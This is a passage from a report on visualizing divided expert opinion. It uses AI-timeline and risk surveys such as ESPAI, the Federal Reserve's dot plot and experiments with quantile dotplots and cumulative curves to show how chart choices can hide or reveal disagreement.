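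Readers are used to 95% bands, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole plot. In ESPAI, the middle 70% of answers for the probability that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%, and the middle 95% would cover nearly everything from 0% to 100%. Adamczewski also tried the middle 80% and 70%, and chose the middle 50% as the widest range that was still informative.

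Shading the middle half of the forecasts has the weaknesses of a box plot, so a range from 1% to 60% could hide two separate groups. The edges of the shading also do not trace any one person's forecast, because different people can be at the 25th percentile in different years.

### Mean or median curves

Adamczewski also replaced the mean with the median. Timeline curves can be combined vertically, using the probabilities people give for a given year, or horizontally, using the years at which they reach a given probability. Taking the mean horizontally fails because a few people name enormous numbers. The mean answer for when full automation of labor would have a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

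Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers than the ordinary mean. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric one is about 3.2%. Changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers the ordinary mean to 5.05% and the geometric one to 1.0%. The method doesn't work on ESPAI's data because so many of the fitted curves are at 0% or 100% in any given year.

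The median gives the same curve whether it is taken vertically, over the experts' probabilities for each year, or horizontally, over the years in which their curves reach each probability. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that it holds under certain conditions. The reason is simple when the number of experts is odd and every curve rises continuously. If more than half of the experts give 2050 a probability of at least 30%, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30%. Those experts' curves all reach 30% by 2050, so the median year for a 30% chance is 2050 or earlier. With an even number of experts, averaging the two middle values can give different results in the two directions.

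The table gives the years in which Adamczewski's curve and his recalculated versions of the earlier ones reach three probabilities.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined median reaches 80% before either mean curve, although it draws on answers to both questions. In each case Adamczewski compared, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, which made the date look more certain. This happens because the median does not depend on how far the minority's answers are from the rest. In the early years, a few people with high probabilities pull the mean up, and in the later years a few doubters hold it down.

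In a divided panel, the median can hide the minority completely. Suppose that five of nine experts are sure an event will happen in 2035 and the other four are sure it will happen in 2095. The mean curve stays at 56% for the sixty years in between, which is at least a sign of something unusual. The median curve jumps from 0% to 100% in 2035, as if nobody disagreed. If one of the five switches to 2095, the median curve jumps in 2095 instead.

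*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds the median curve better calibrated than the mean curve when experts are independent and individually well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that averaging tends to widen the combined forecast, which helps if each expert's own forecast is too narrow. AI researchers read much of the same work, and nobody can check most of their long-range forecasts yet, so neither result settles which curve forecasts better in AI surveys. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. The mean is better for a chart meant to reveal disagreement, but only if the individual answers are shown next to it.

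### Two groups in 2080

Adamczewski's clearest evidence of division comes from histograms of respondents' probabilities for single years. For full automation of labor by 2040 or 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a tail gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, responses formed two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, and Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised". For 2500, a majority was nearly certain it would have happened by then, with a tail of doubters.

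Answers to the task-based question showed a milder form of the same general pattern, and their histograms never split strongly into two groups. The average curves for both questions rise smoothly, so a reader cannot tell from them that one question divides respondents sharply.

The data for a single year of one kind of cumulative plot can also be used to make the other kind. Plotting the share of respondents whose probability for 2080 is at or below each value gives a cumulative plot of respondents. For full automation of labor, the curve would rise steeply near 0%, climb slowly through the middle and rise steeply again near 100%.

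ESPAI did not ask about 2080 or 2100 directly, so the histograms' values come from curves fitted to three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses at least one of those points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98%. Adamczewski found that the usual fitting method produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Using curves that pass exactly through all three points barely changed the averages, but fitting errors could matter more in a histogram, where they can move a respondent from 90% into the bar next to 100%.

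Question wording also produces part of the spread. The fixed-years version leads people to give later dates. For tasks, the 50% point was 34 years ahead in that version and 17 years ahead in the fixed-probabilities version. For a retail salesperson's job, the median view in the fixed-years version was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of answers in the fixed-probabilities version put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

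This could affect the split in 2080. In the fixed-probabilities version of the question about full automation of labor, at least 15% of people said it would be 90% likely within 35 years. In the fixed-years version, at most 15% gave a probability above 60% even for 50 years ahead. If the histograms combine both versions, as the average curves do, people who got the fixed-probabilities version may be overrepresented in the cluster near 100%. Separate histograms for the two versions would show how much of the split remains.

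Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that, because the answers are so sensitive to framing, purists might prefer to call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that experts disagree. He still thinks that combining the versions is necessary to produce useful results.

His decision to combine tasks and occupations is more debatable. He argues that the two questions describe nearly the same event and that readers will remember only one date. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for either question, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. But Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differ in other ways. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed others about specific jobs. Combining answers that differ by almost 70 years at the 50%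 point also widens the shaded area, and readers would interpret the whole width as disagreement between people. Plotting two curves in one chart, each with its own shading, would prevent this.

### How well people read cumulative curves

*Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987), the classic experiment on reading these curves, tested nine displays of an uncertain quantity on well-educated people with little or no technical training. It did not test displays of disagreement among experts. Participants had to find the mean, the probability that the quantity would exceed a given value, and the probability that it would fall between two values. Different displays worked best for different questions. Cumulative curves shown alone severely misled some people about the mean. A "rusty" knowledge of statistics did not help, and even people with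 a good basic knowledge did worse than Ibrekk and Morgan had hoped.

The mean is hard to find because it does not correspond to a fixed height on the curve. On a linear axis from 0% to 100%, it is the area above the curve as a share of the whole plot. Few people can judge that by eye, and on a logarithmic axis the area no longer gives the mean. Readers can easily mistake the point where the curve crosses 50%, which is the median, for the mean. In the invented panel, the curve stays at 50% for answers from 2% to just below 20%, but the mean is 27.3%, where the curve is at 55%.

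Ibrekk and Morgan recommended that, until there was more evidence, the cumulative curve be placed directly above a density curve with the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both. Two decades later, *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a report by Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues for the US government's climate research program, gave similar advice about pairing the curves. For a panel of twenty, a mark for each answer would be safer than a density curve, which can show a false group or hide a real one depending on its bandwidth.

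Later experiments also found that cumulative curves work well for some questions and poorly for others. *Decision Making for Risk Management* (Edwards, Snyder and colleagues, 2012) compared ten displays across eight scenarios. People estimated probabilities most accurately with complementary cumulative curves, which slope downward because they show the chance of exceeding each value. Error bars and box plots worked best for estimating means and deciding whether to act.

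*Visual communication of uncertainty in continuous distributions* (Marcus, 2014) found that people answered factual questions better with cumulative and quantile plots than with box plots or density curves. (A quantile plot is normally a cumulative plot with the axes swapped.) But the advantage appeared only among people who were good with numbers. Adding a cumulative curve to another display also helped only that group. Cumulative curves may therefore suit a technical report better than a newspaper.

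Medical research suggests that the direction of the curve matters too. Gresh, Deleris and Gasparini (2012), in *Visualizing Risk*, report that people understand survival curves, which fall over time, more easily than mortality curves, which rise, and that instruction helps a great deal. A chart of AI risk estimates could also slope downward, showing the share of experts whose estimates were at or above each probability. Readers could then see what share of experts put the risk at 10% or more. The curve would still be level between the two groups, at a height equal to the upper group's share.

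None of these experiments asked people to find separate groups of experts, and neither did a later one that tested cumulative plots with bus arrival times. It is therefore unknown how many readers would recognize a flat stretch as a gap in opinion. Some may assume that many people gave the answers it covers, when nobody did. A short label on the line, such as "no expert answered between 2% and 20%", would prevent that mistake.

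## Dot plots of respondents and quantile dotplots

A dot chart shows a gap between two groups of experts as empty space, while a cumulative curve shows it as a flat stretch that readers may overlook. Two kinds of dot chart look alike but mean different things. Each dot in a respondent dot plot is one person who answered, while each dot in a quantile dotplot is an equal share of a distribution. Twenty dots in a quantile dotplot could therefore represent 20 people, 1,321 people or one person's forecast.

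### Strips, jitter and stacks

The simplest respondent dot plot is a strip, which shows each person's answer as a dot on a single line. Dots for identical answers land on the same spot, and dots for close answers overlap. If the dots are 4 millimeters wide and the percent axis is 100 millimeters long, the twenty invented answers appear as one merged mark at the left end and eight separate dots from 20% to 90%. A reader might count one skeptic and eight worried experts, when there are ten of each.

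This problem is called overplotting. One remedy is jitter, which moves each dot up or down by a random amount so that fewer overlap. The height of a dot then means nothing, and the chart should have a note saying so. Moving dots sideways would change the answers they show. On this axis, a shift of one millimeter would turn 0.001% into about 1%.

Designers can also make the dots transparent, so that overlapping dots look darker, but this only works for small heaps. If one dot blocks 10% of the background, k dots on the same spot block 1 − 0.9ᵏ of it, which is 65% for ten dots and 99.5% for fifty. A heap of fifty dots therefore looks as black as a heap of five hundred.

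A stacked dot plot puts the dots in columns, where readers can count them. The statistician Leland Wilkinson described a method for this in 1999. The computer starts at the lowest answer and stacks it in a column with every answer within one dot's width. It then repeats this from the lowest answer not yet in a column. The designer doesn't have to choose where bins start, but dot width has the same effect as bin width.

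With four-millimeter dots, the columns for the invented panel contain 10, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 dots on the percent axis. On the earlier logarithmic axis, which leaves out the answer of zero, they contain 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 5 and 3. The tallest column moves from the left end toward the right, as the histogram's tallest bar did. But each dot is still one person, so on both axes readers can count the people on either side of the gap. Stacking shifts some answers slightly, so the experts who said 0.001% and 2% are in the same column on the percent axis.

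Stacks and jitter both fail with thousands of answers. At least half of the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's first extinction question were 5% or less. On a 100-millimeter percent axis, more than 650 dots would have to fit into the first five millimeters. Dots one millimeter wide, packed as tightly as possible, would form a block about ten centimeters high. The designer can shrink the dots until the chart is effectively a histogram, show a random selection of people, or let each dot stand for several people.

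### The Federal Reserve's dots

The best-known respondent dot plot comes from the US Federal Reserve. Four times a year since 2012, it has published a chart of where its policymakers think its main interest rate should be at the end of the current year and later years. Every governor and every president of the 12 regional banks gets a dot, including those not currently voting on rates (Atlanta Fed, 2019). Some investors mistook these individual judgments about the appropriate rate for a straightforward prediction.

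The Fed's chart for June 2026 shows how useful individual dots can be. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that nine officials thought the Fed would need to raise its rate that year, eight thought it should stay the same, and one wanted a cut. The chart had 18 dots for 19 officials because Kevin Warsh, the new chair, did not submit a projection.

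Three of the nine who expected higher rates thought a single quarter-point increase would be enough. The median of the 18 projections is therefore halfway between no change and one quarter-point increase, although the Fed normally moves in quarter-point steps. The dots show that participants were evenly split over whether rates would rise, which readers can't tell from the median alone. If Warsh had submitted a dot, the median would have moved to one side or the other.

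The Fed began marking the median in its published projections in 2015. Olson and Wessel report in *Improving The Fed’s Dots* that former vice chair Don Kohn wanted the Fed to stop, because the median may represent such a small committee poorly and draws too much attention to one narrow path for rates.

The chart doesn't show why officials disagree. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz list several possible reasons in *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026), a post on their blog Money and Banking. An official who projects a high rate may expect more growth or inflation than others, have a different view of what rate is neutral for the economy, or favor a stronger response to the same outlook. The Fed publishes forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment alongside the dots, but readers can't tell which forecasts and which dot came from the same person. *Connect the Dots*,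 an earlier post on the same blog, points out that the four medians may represent the views of four different people.

The San Francisco Fed's *The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023) measured how far apart the dots were over time. Disagreement about rates was correlated with disagreement about future inflation, but factors unrelated to the economic outlook also played a large role. A high dot therefore often doesn't reflect a forecast of high inflation.

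The same problem would arise in an AI survey. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of human-level AI by 2040 and the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and on each question five say 10% and five say 90%. The five who expect human-level AI by 2040 may be the same five who expect a catastrophe, which would suggest that their fears depend on their timelines. Or they may be the five who don't expect one. The two dot plots would look the same in either case.

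Comparisons between dates have this problem too. If five experts say 10% and five say 90% in two successive years, nobody may have changed their mind, or all ten may have switched sides. Matching each person's answers across dates can distinguish these cases. In the Harvard audience survey, it showed that 29 people had moved up and 6 had moved down. Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* notes that officials also join and leave the Fed's committee, so the dots on its chart may shift even if nobody changes their mind.

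Each dot also doesn't show how sure the person is, so a confident official and one who is nearly guessing get identical dots. Warsh remarked that his colleagues had submitted their projections in pencil, "those kind with the big erasers", and that they would not feel bound by them six weeks later.

The future of the Fed's dot plot is uncertain. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the dot plot is probably more trouble than it is worth because the Fed has been a bad forecaster. Warsh has ordered a review of the Fed's communications, though the Federal Reserve (2026) still published officials' projections after its September meeting. Hoffman's complaint is mainly about the forecasts, which would have been just as wrong in any other chart format.

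### Linking answers without revealing names

Designers can link a respondent's answers by drawing a line between their dots or, for two questions, by making a scatter plot with one dot per person. The Fed already collects the information needed for this. According to Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, it waits five years to publish which forecasts came from the same official and ten years to publish the names. They want it to publish both with each new set of projections, so that the public can hold individual officials to account.

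Other proposals would link the forecasts without naming the forecasters. Olson and Wessel report considerable support for this among people who follow the Fed. Officials worry that if names were published, the public would focus on the chair's dot and treat every decision as a win or loss for the chair.

Leaving out names does not guarantee anonymity in a small group. Fortune (2019) noted that analysts had suspicions about who had placed which dot. In June 2026, it was publicly known that none of the dots was Warsh's. With only 18 people left and many public speeches to compare, an unusual dot is easier to attribute.

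AI risk panels face the same difficulty because many prominent experts have made their estimates public. Roman Yampolskiy's public figure is 99.99%. If a report named him as one of twenty participants and its chart had a dot at 99.99%, readers could guess that the dot was his. If the chart also linked each respondent's answers across questions, they could then find his other answers, including those on questions he had never discussed in public.

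Linking can also expose people whose individual answers are all common, because their combination of answers may be unique. Three questions with three possible answers each allow 27 combinations, so everyone on a panel of twenty could have a different one. Organizers can reduce the risk by not publishing a list of participants or by grouping answers above 95%, but grouping hides the difference between 96% and 99.99%. Asking participants for permission before the survey avoids this loss, although they might answer more cautiously if they know that others may identify them.

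### One bar for each researcher

One chart in the 2023 ESPAI survey keeps each person's answers together. Respondents assumed that machines would exist that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possibilities for the long-run effects: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. In the chart, each respondent is a thin vertical bar with five segments, one for each outcome, and the bars stand side by side.

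This shows how respondents combine hopes and fears, which five separate dot plots, one for each outcome, could not show. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%.

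The bars also show how uncertain each respondent is. Someone certain of one outcome has a bar with a single segment, and someone with no idea might have five equal segments, so a polarized panel would look different from an undecided one.

The chart includes a random 800 of the 2,704 people who answered the question. With a bar for everyone, the bars could be too narrow to print. If the chart is 160 millimeters wide and printed at 300 dots per inch, it is about 1,890 printed dots across. That leaves a little over two dots for each of 800 bars, but less than one for each of 2,704.

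The selection is large enough to distort the picture very little. In the full group, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. In about 95% of random selections of 800, that figure would be between 35% and 41%. Even in a group of ten respondents, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one was shown as a bar. The few dozen random lines in ESPAI's timeline charts were a much less reliable sample. But random selection cannot correct for any differences between the researchers who answered the survey and those who didn't, and only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part.

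The order of the bars matters more. Grace and colleagues sorted them from left to right by a weighted sum of each person's five probabilities, as a measure of overall optimism. The caption doesn't give the weights, but a simple choice would be 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, from extremely good to extremely bad. With those weights, a person who is certain of a neutral outcome scores 0, and so does one who gives a 50% chance to each extreme. Their bars would stand next to each other in the middle of the chart, although they expect very different futures.

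The weights can also change who looks like an optimist. Suppose someone gives 90% to "on balance good" and 10% to "extremely bad". With the weights above, this person scores 0.7, which is optimistic. If we instead treat human extinction as ten times as bad as an outcome that is merely bad on balance, and set the extreme weights to 10 and −10, the same answers score −0.1, which is slightly pessimistic.

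Because of this order, the chart is a poor guide to how many people fear extinction. People who gave extremely bad outcomes a 20% probability are scattered among people who gave them 0%, so the edge of that segment is jagged. Sorting the bars by the probability of extremely bad outcomes alone would make the edge step in one direction, forming a cumulative curve with its axes swapped. A reader could then find where the edge crosses 10% and see that 38% of the bars are beyond that point. But this order would scramble the hopeful part of the chart, so the best solution is to draw the bars twice, once in each order.

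Sorting can also make divided opinion look like a gradual change from optimism to pessimism. Two camps would appear as a sudden change between neighboring bars, but if a few people held intermediate views, the change would spread over only a few bars and be easy to miss.

Whatever the order, the three middle segments of each bar are hard to compare because they start at different heights from bar to bar, while the top and bottom segments start at a fixed edge. Small probabilities also disappear, as on any percent axis. The survey's anonymized answers are public, so a designer can plot these probabilities on a logarithmic axis instead.

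### How to make a quantile dotplot

A quantile dotplot doesn't try to show every person. It replaces a distribution with a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, introduced it for forecasts on phone screens. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the number of dots, n.
2. For each i from 1 to n, find the quantile at (i − 0.5)/n. This is the value with that share of the distribution at or below it.
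3. Stack the resulting values into columns as Wilkinson's method does.

With 20 dots, the quantiles are at 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on to 97.5%, so each dot is at the middle of the 5% of the distribution it represents. Kay and colleagues considered drawing random values instead, but that would give a different plot each time.

For the invented panel, the 2.5% quantile is the lowest answer, the 7.5% quantile is the second lowest, and so on. A quantile dotplot with 20 dots is therefore identical to the panel's respondent dot plot. The two charts differ only when the number of dots does not equal the number of people.

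If a designer used five dots for the panel, many programs would put the middle dot at the median of 11%, in the gap where nobody answered. Setting the software to place dots only at values that respondents gave would prevent this.

### How many dots to use

The number of dots determines how large a group can be and still not get a dot. ESPAI's first extinction question had 1,321 respondents, so with 20 dots, each dot stands for about 66 people. The table shows the largest group that could be left without a dot. A group at either end of the scale needs fewer people to get one, because the first and last dots are only half a dot's share of respondents from the ends.

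| Number of dots | People per dot | Largest group that can vanish in the middle | Largest group that can vanish at an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 66 | 33 |
| 50 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| 100 | 13 | 13 | 6 |

With 20 dots, a single dot would represent nearly all of the researchers who answered above 70%, of whom there were at most about 66. A dot can also exaggerate the size of a group, because 34 people at the top of the scale would get a whole dot, which a reader would take to mean 66 people.

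A gap in a respondent dot plot without jitter or stacking therefore means that nobody gave those answers, while a gap in a quantile dotplot means only that fewer than one dot's worth of people did. With 20 dots for ESPAI, up to 66 researchers could have given answers inside a gap.

Jessica Hullman, one of the designers of the quantile dotplot, gives an example in her post *Subtleties of discretized density plots*. Her plot has 20 dots, with two stacked near the right end and none between 13 and 14. Values from 13 to 14 are still possible. The dots are farther apart near the ends because the distribution is thinner there, and readers have to spread them out mentally. One reader of the post estimated that about one and a half dots belonged between 13 and 14, but found the process distracting and not very intuitive.

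Hullman also asks how much it matters if readers mistake hypothetical values for real observations. In a chart of expert estimates, some readers will probably assume that 20 dots mean 20 experts. A note such as "each dot represents about 66 researchers" would correct this and show that the chart may leave out small groups.

More dots show more detail but are harder to count. People can tell at a glance how many objects they see, up to about four or five, which psychologists call subitizing. In Kay and colleagues' 20-dot bus forecasts, the columns were rarely more than five dots high, so readers could often do this. With 100 dots, readers could still count the few at the ends, but the crowded middle became overwhelming.

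Column width also affects height, because when the dots are round and touch each other, a wider column has to be taller. In a 20-dot plot of the ESPAI answers, about ten dots would land at the left end of a percent axis. If each dot were five millimeters wide and the axis 100 millimeters long, those ten dots would form one or two columns with a combined height of about 50 millimeters. Smaller dots would form more and shorter columns but would be harder to see. A logarithmic axis would spread out the low answers.

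Wide columns can also hide a gap, as wide bins can, so designers should try several dot sizes. For large surveys, 50 or 100 dots are safer than 20 because readers need to find small groups as well as count large ones. If a panel has fewer than about 100 people, each person should usually get a dot.

### Estimating when a bus will come

Kay and colleagues tested whether people read probabilities more accurately from dots than from smooth curves. Of their 541 participants, 90% already used OneBusAway, a phone app that predicts when buses will arrive. The experiment compared quantile dotplots with 20 and 100 dots, density curves, and stripe plots, which show 50 possible arrival times as thin lines.

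Each participant saw all four chart types, each in a different situation and after a brief tutorial on how to read it. One situation was about whether there was time to get coffee before the bus came. Participants used a slider to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that the bus would arrive within ten minutes. Kay and colleagues compared these answers with the probabilities in the forecast.

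People slightly overestimated probabilities with all four charts, but their estimates varied least with 20 dots. When the true probability was 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with density curves or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes. Estimates from density curves were about 1.15 times as variable as those from 20 dots, with a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.26. The 1.15 figure is a ratio of standard deviations, although the paper describes it as a difference in variance. The improvement over density curves is one to three percentage points.

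The modest gain disappeared with 100 dots, probably because people stopped counting and judged areas, as they would with a curve. Participants rated their confidence at 81 out of 100 on average with 20 dots, compared with 73 with 100 dots. Their confidence was related to their accuracy only with 20 dots, and the relationship was weak. But they gave the dots 43 out of 100 for visual appeal, compared with 66 for density curves.

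### Deciding when to leave for the bus

More accurate estimates do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested this by paying people according to how well they timed their trips to a bus stop. They analyzed data from 408 online workers, who each saw one of ten displays up to 40 times.

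The control display showed only a predicted arrival time. Three others added a sentence giving a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would arrive at that time or later. The remaining six were an interval, a density curve, a density curve with an interval, quantile dotplots with 20 or 50 dots, and a cumulative curve. The cumulative curve sloped downward, and its height at each time showed the chance of still catching the bus.

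In one scenario, participants were watching television at home before taking a bus to brunch with friends. They earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. Leaving a minute later therefore gained them 22 coins if they still caught the bus, but missing it meant a long wait and less time at brunch. After each choice, the program picked an arrival time at random from the forecast and showed participants the result. The coins became a cash bonus at the end.

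Luck affects what a person earns on any one trip, so Fernandes and colleagues calculated the average payoff each choice would bring if the person made it many times. They divided this by the average payoff of the best possible choice. A score of 100% means the person made the best choice possible with that forecast.

By the last trial, people shown 50 dots scored 97% on average, five percentage points more than those shown no uncertainty information. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, roughly 4 points lower than in the control group. People shown cumulative curves did nearly as well, followed by those shown 20 dots. The result for cumulative curves is encouraging because earlier research had suggested that the public found them difficult.

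People who read the 60% or 99% sentence did almost as well as those with 20 dots, but those who read the 85% sentence barely improved over the 40 trials. Average scores were almost the same for the 99% sentence and 20 dots, but individual scores varied more with the sentence. Fernandes and colleagues think that a single probability suits only some decisions, while a full distribution lets people choose how much risk to take. A report on AI risk that gives only the share of experts with estimates above 10% has a similar limitation, because some readers will care about 1% or 50%.

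### From buses to experts

Both experiments showed people one forecast of when one bus would arrive, not a set of different people's estimates of a probability. Each dot in the bus forecast is a possible arrival time, so the share of dots before ten minutes is the chance that the bus will come by then. In a dot plot of experts, the dots are people, and the share of experts in any part of the plot is not the chance of a catastrophe.

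Some of the results should still carry over. Counting the dots on one side of a line is the same task whether the dots represent arrival times or people, so readers could probably use a quantile dotplot to judge what share of experts answered 10% or more. Fernandes and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other decisions that require estimating the probability of a range of values. But their participants had 40 chances to learn from their mistakes, while someone looking at a chart of extinction estimates gets no such feedback.

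Each bus forecast in the second experiment had a single most likely arrival time, so participants never had to recognize two separate clusters. They also never had to decide whether a lone dot far from the rest represented a group or one extreme answer. Testing either skill would require charts of divided panels, with questions about how many groups there are and how many people are in each.

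## How readers interpret a chart of divided opinion

Someone can read every value on a chart of expert estimates correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Three of the twenty invented experts put the risk at 70% or higher, which a histogram or cumulative curve would show as 15% of the panel. A reader who remembers only "15%" may later think the risk itself is 15%.

### Shares mistaken for probabilities

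Readers can infer little about a panel's average estimate from the share of experts who answer at or above a given probability. If 15% of a panel answers 50% or more, the mean could be as low as 7.5%, if those people all say exactly 50% and everyone else says 0%. It could also be almost 57.5%, if those people all say 100% and everyone else says just under 50%. The share and the mean are certain to match only if everyone answers 0% or 100%.

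Election forecasts are a close parallel because they can give either a candidate's expected share of the vote or the probability that the candidate will win. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether Americans confuse the two. Their 4,151 participants, from a Pew Research Center panel, read about a made-up Senate race. Some read the vote share, some the probability of winning, and some both. Everyone then estimated both quantities.

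Of the people who read only the probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one percentage point of it, compared with 2.1% of those who read both numbers. Among those who read only the vote share, who could match the probability only by chance, 0.6% did so. About one in twelve of the people who read only the probability therefore seem to have mistaken it for a vote share.

A looser kind of confusion was more common. In all, 38% of participants gave the same number for the candidate's vote share and chance of winning, though this includes 17% who answered 50% for both, a sensible answer for a tied race. People who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote put the chance of winning at 59.6% on average, although the matching probability was 87%. People who read the 87% figure expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote.

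Mistaking a vote share for a chance of winning is the error closest to reading "15% of experts" as a 15% risk. But the participants read sentences, not charts, and a vote share does help determine who wins, so the error could be larger or smaller with expert surveys. It may also depend on how attentive people are. In a second study, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game for money, and only 36 misreported the probability more than once.

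Readers were less likely to mistake the share of experts for the risk itself when they read both the share and the panel's estimate, so a chart that gives a share should print the panel's median or mean estimate beside it. Giving the share as a count instead of a percentage should also help, since "3 of 20 experts answered 70% or more" is hard to mistake for a 15% risk.

### Sorting answers into two sides

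Readers may also simplify the distribution itself. In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) report studies with 1,851 people, who tended to sort continuous data into two categories and judge it by the difference between them. When people combined conflicting scientific reports, they noticed which side each report favored but misjudged how much weight to give stronger and weaker results. The same effect appeared with common types of chart and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, with menu prices and factories' carbon dioxide emissions.

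Suppose a reader splits the invented panel at 50%, into experts who think the catastrophe probably won't happen and experts who think it probably will. Thirteen experts are below the line, four above it and three on it. If all thirteen low answers changed to 49%, these counts would stay the same, but the mean would double from 27.3% to about 54%.

The result also depends on which probability the reader uses as the cutoff for concern. With a cutoff of 50%, the panel looks mostly reassured, but at 10% it splits ten to ten. A designer who adds a gridline or changes the color at one of these values may be choosing the cutoff for the reader.

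Sorting estimates into two groups does the least harm when the panel is polarized and the dividing line falls in the gap. In that case it hides only the differences within each group, such as the one between 20% and 90%. It does more harm when the panel has no distinct groups. A panel spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a panel split between 10% and 90% both have half their members on each side of 50%, so a reader who sorts them at that line will see two camps in both. Designers who want to show a real division should also consider whether their chart would suggest one where none exists.

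### Whether readers see two groups

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested how well people recognize the shape of a set of forecasts. They showed 440 US adults temperature forecasts to 2099 from 22 climate models. Each person saw one of four designs: 22 separate lines, nine representative lines, a median line with a 95% band, or a median line with both a 95% and a 50% band. The forecasts had either their real distribution or an artificial one that was evenly spread, bell-shaped or two-peaked. Participants chose which of several small charts matched the overall shape, and which matched the distribution in 2099.

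For every distribution, the 22 lines conveyed the overall shape better than the bands did. The difference was largest for evenly spread forecasts, where the estimated chance of a correct answer was 64 percentage points higher with the 22 lines than with the double band. People who saw the double band were also more likely to mistake two-peaked or evenly spread forecasts for a bell curve.

Matching the distribution in 2099 is closer to reading a chart of experts' answers to one question, but the evidence from that task is weaker. For two-peaked forecasts, the advantage of 22 lines over the bands was small enough to be chance. Nine lines had no advantage, with estimates two to five points below those for the bands. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the test of overall shape may also have favored the lines because its answer options were line charts.

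When the forecasts were bell-shaped, people shown bands recognized the overall shape less often than people shown lines. The bands may therefore have led many people to guess by giving them little information about shape, rather than making them see a bell curve.

Participants also judged what was possible by where the marks ended. A 95% band leaves out the most extreme forecasts, and people shown one were much more likely to choose the lower of two values as a realistic upper limit. In a second experiment, with 796 people, Zou and colleagues made isolated forecasts fainter. At one level of fading, the estimated chance of choosing the higher limit for two-peaked forecasts fell by 23 percentage points. Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most people probably saw them but gave them less weight. Fading lone estimates to tidy up a chart of expert opinion is therefore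 likely to make readers discount those experts.

Showing only an average has a stronger effect of the same kind. In *Striking a Balance* (2024), 695 people saw real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, without being told the disease, and marked the range of outcomes they thought possible four weeks later. People who saw every forecast as a line marked a range 159 pixels high on average. Those who saw only the mean had no sign of how much the forecasts differed, and they assumed too little uncertainty. Their range averaged 90 pixels, and the actual number of deaths fell inside it less often.

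The most successful design in that study showed eight lines, one from each cluster of forecasts. Compared with showing every line, it reduced the average error in people's predictions by 16%, and by 11% in a second experiment with 389 people. Participants were also about nine points less surprised by the outcome on a 100-point scale. Eight lines also fits an earlier recommendation to show six to nine forecasts. But drawing one line per cluster gives a lone forecast the same weight as a group of twenty. In a chart of expert estimates, that would hide how many experts hold each view.

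Two accurate charts of the same numbers can also leave readers with different impressions of how dangerous a threat is. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 displays of the same death data on 2,549 people. Displays with a cumulative scale consistently affected people's beliefs about the risk. Those charts added up deaths over time, so the result does not apply directly to cumulative plots of respondents.

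### Individuals and group averages

Surveys such as the XPT compare groups of experts, and a chart can show either each group's average or every member's estimate. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, studied how this choice affects the way readers explain differences between groups. In their first experiment, 329 people saw charts of wages for four groups of restaurant workers, with either a bar for each group's average or a dot for each worker. They then rated explanations for the wage differences from 0 to 100. Some explanations were about personal qualities, such as one group working harder, and others were about circumstances, such as one group working in more expensive restaurants.

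The charts contained no evidence for either personal explanations or explanations based on circumstances. Even so, people who saw bars agreed more with the personal explanations by about 7 points, a fairly small effect of 0.32 standard deviations. The choice of chart had no significant effect on agreement with explanations based on circumstances.

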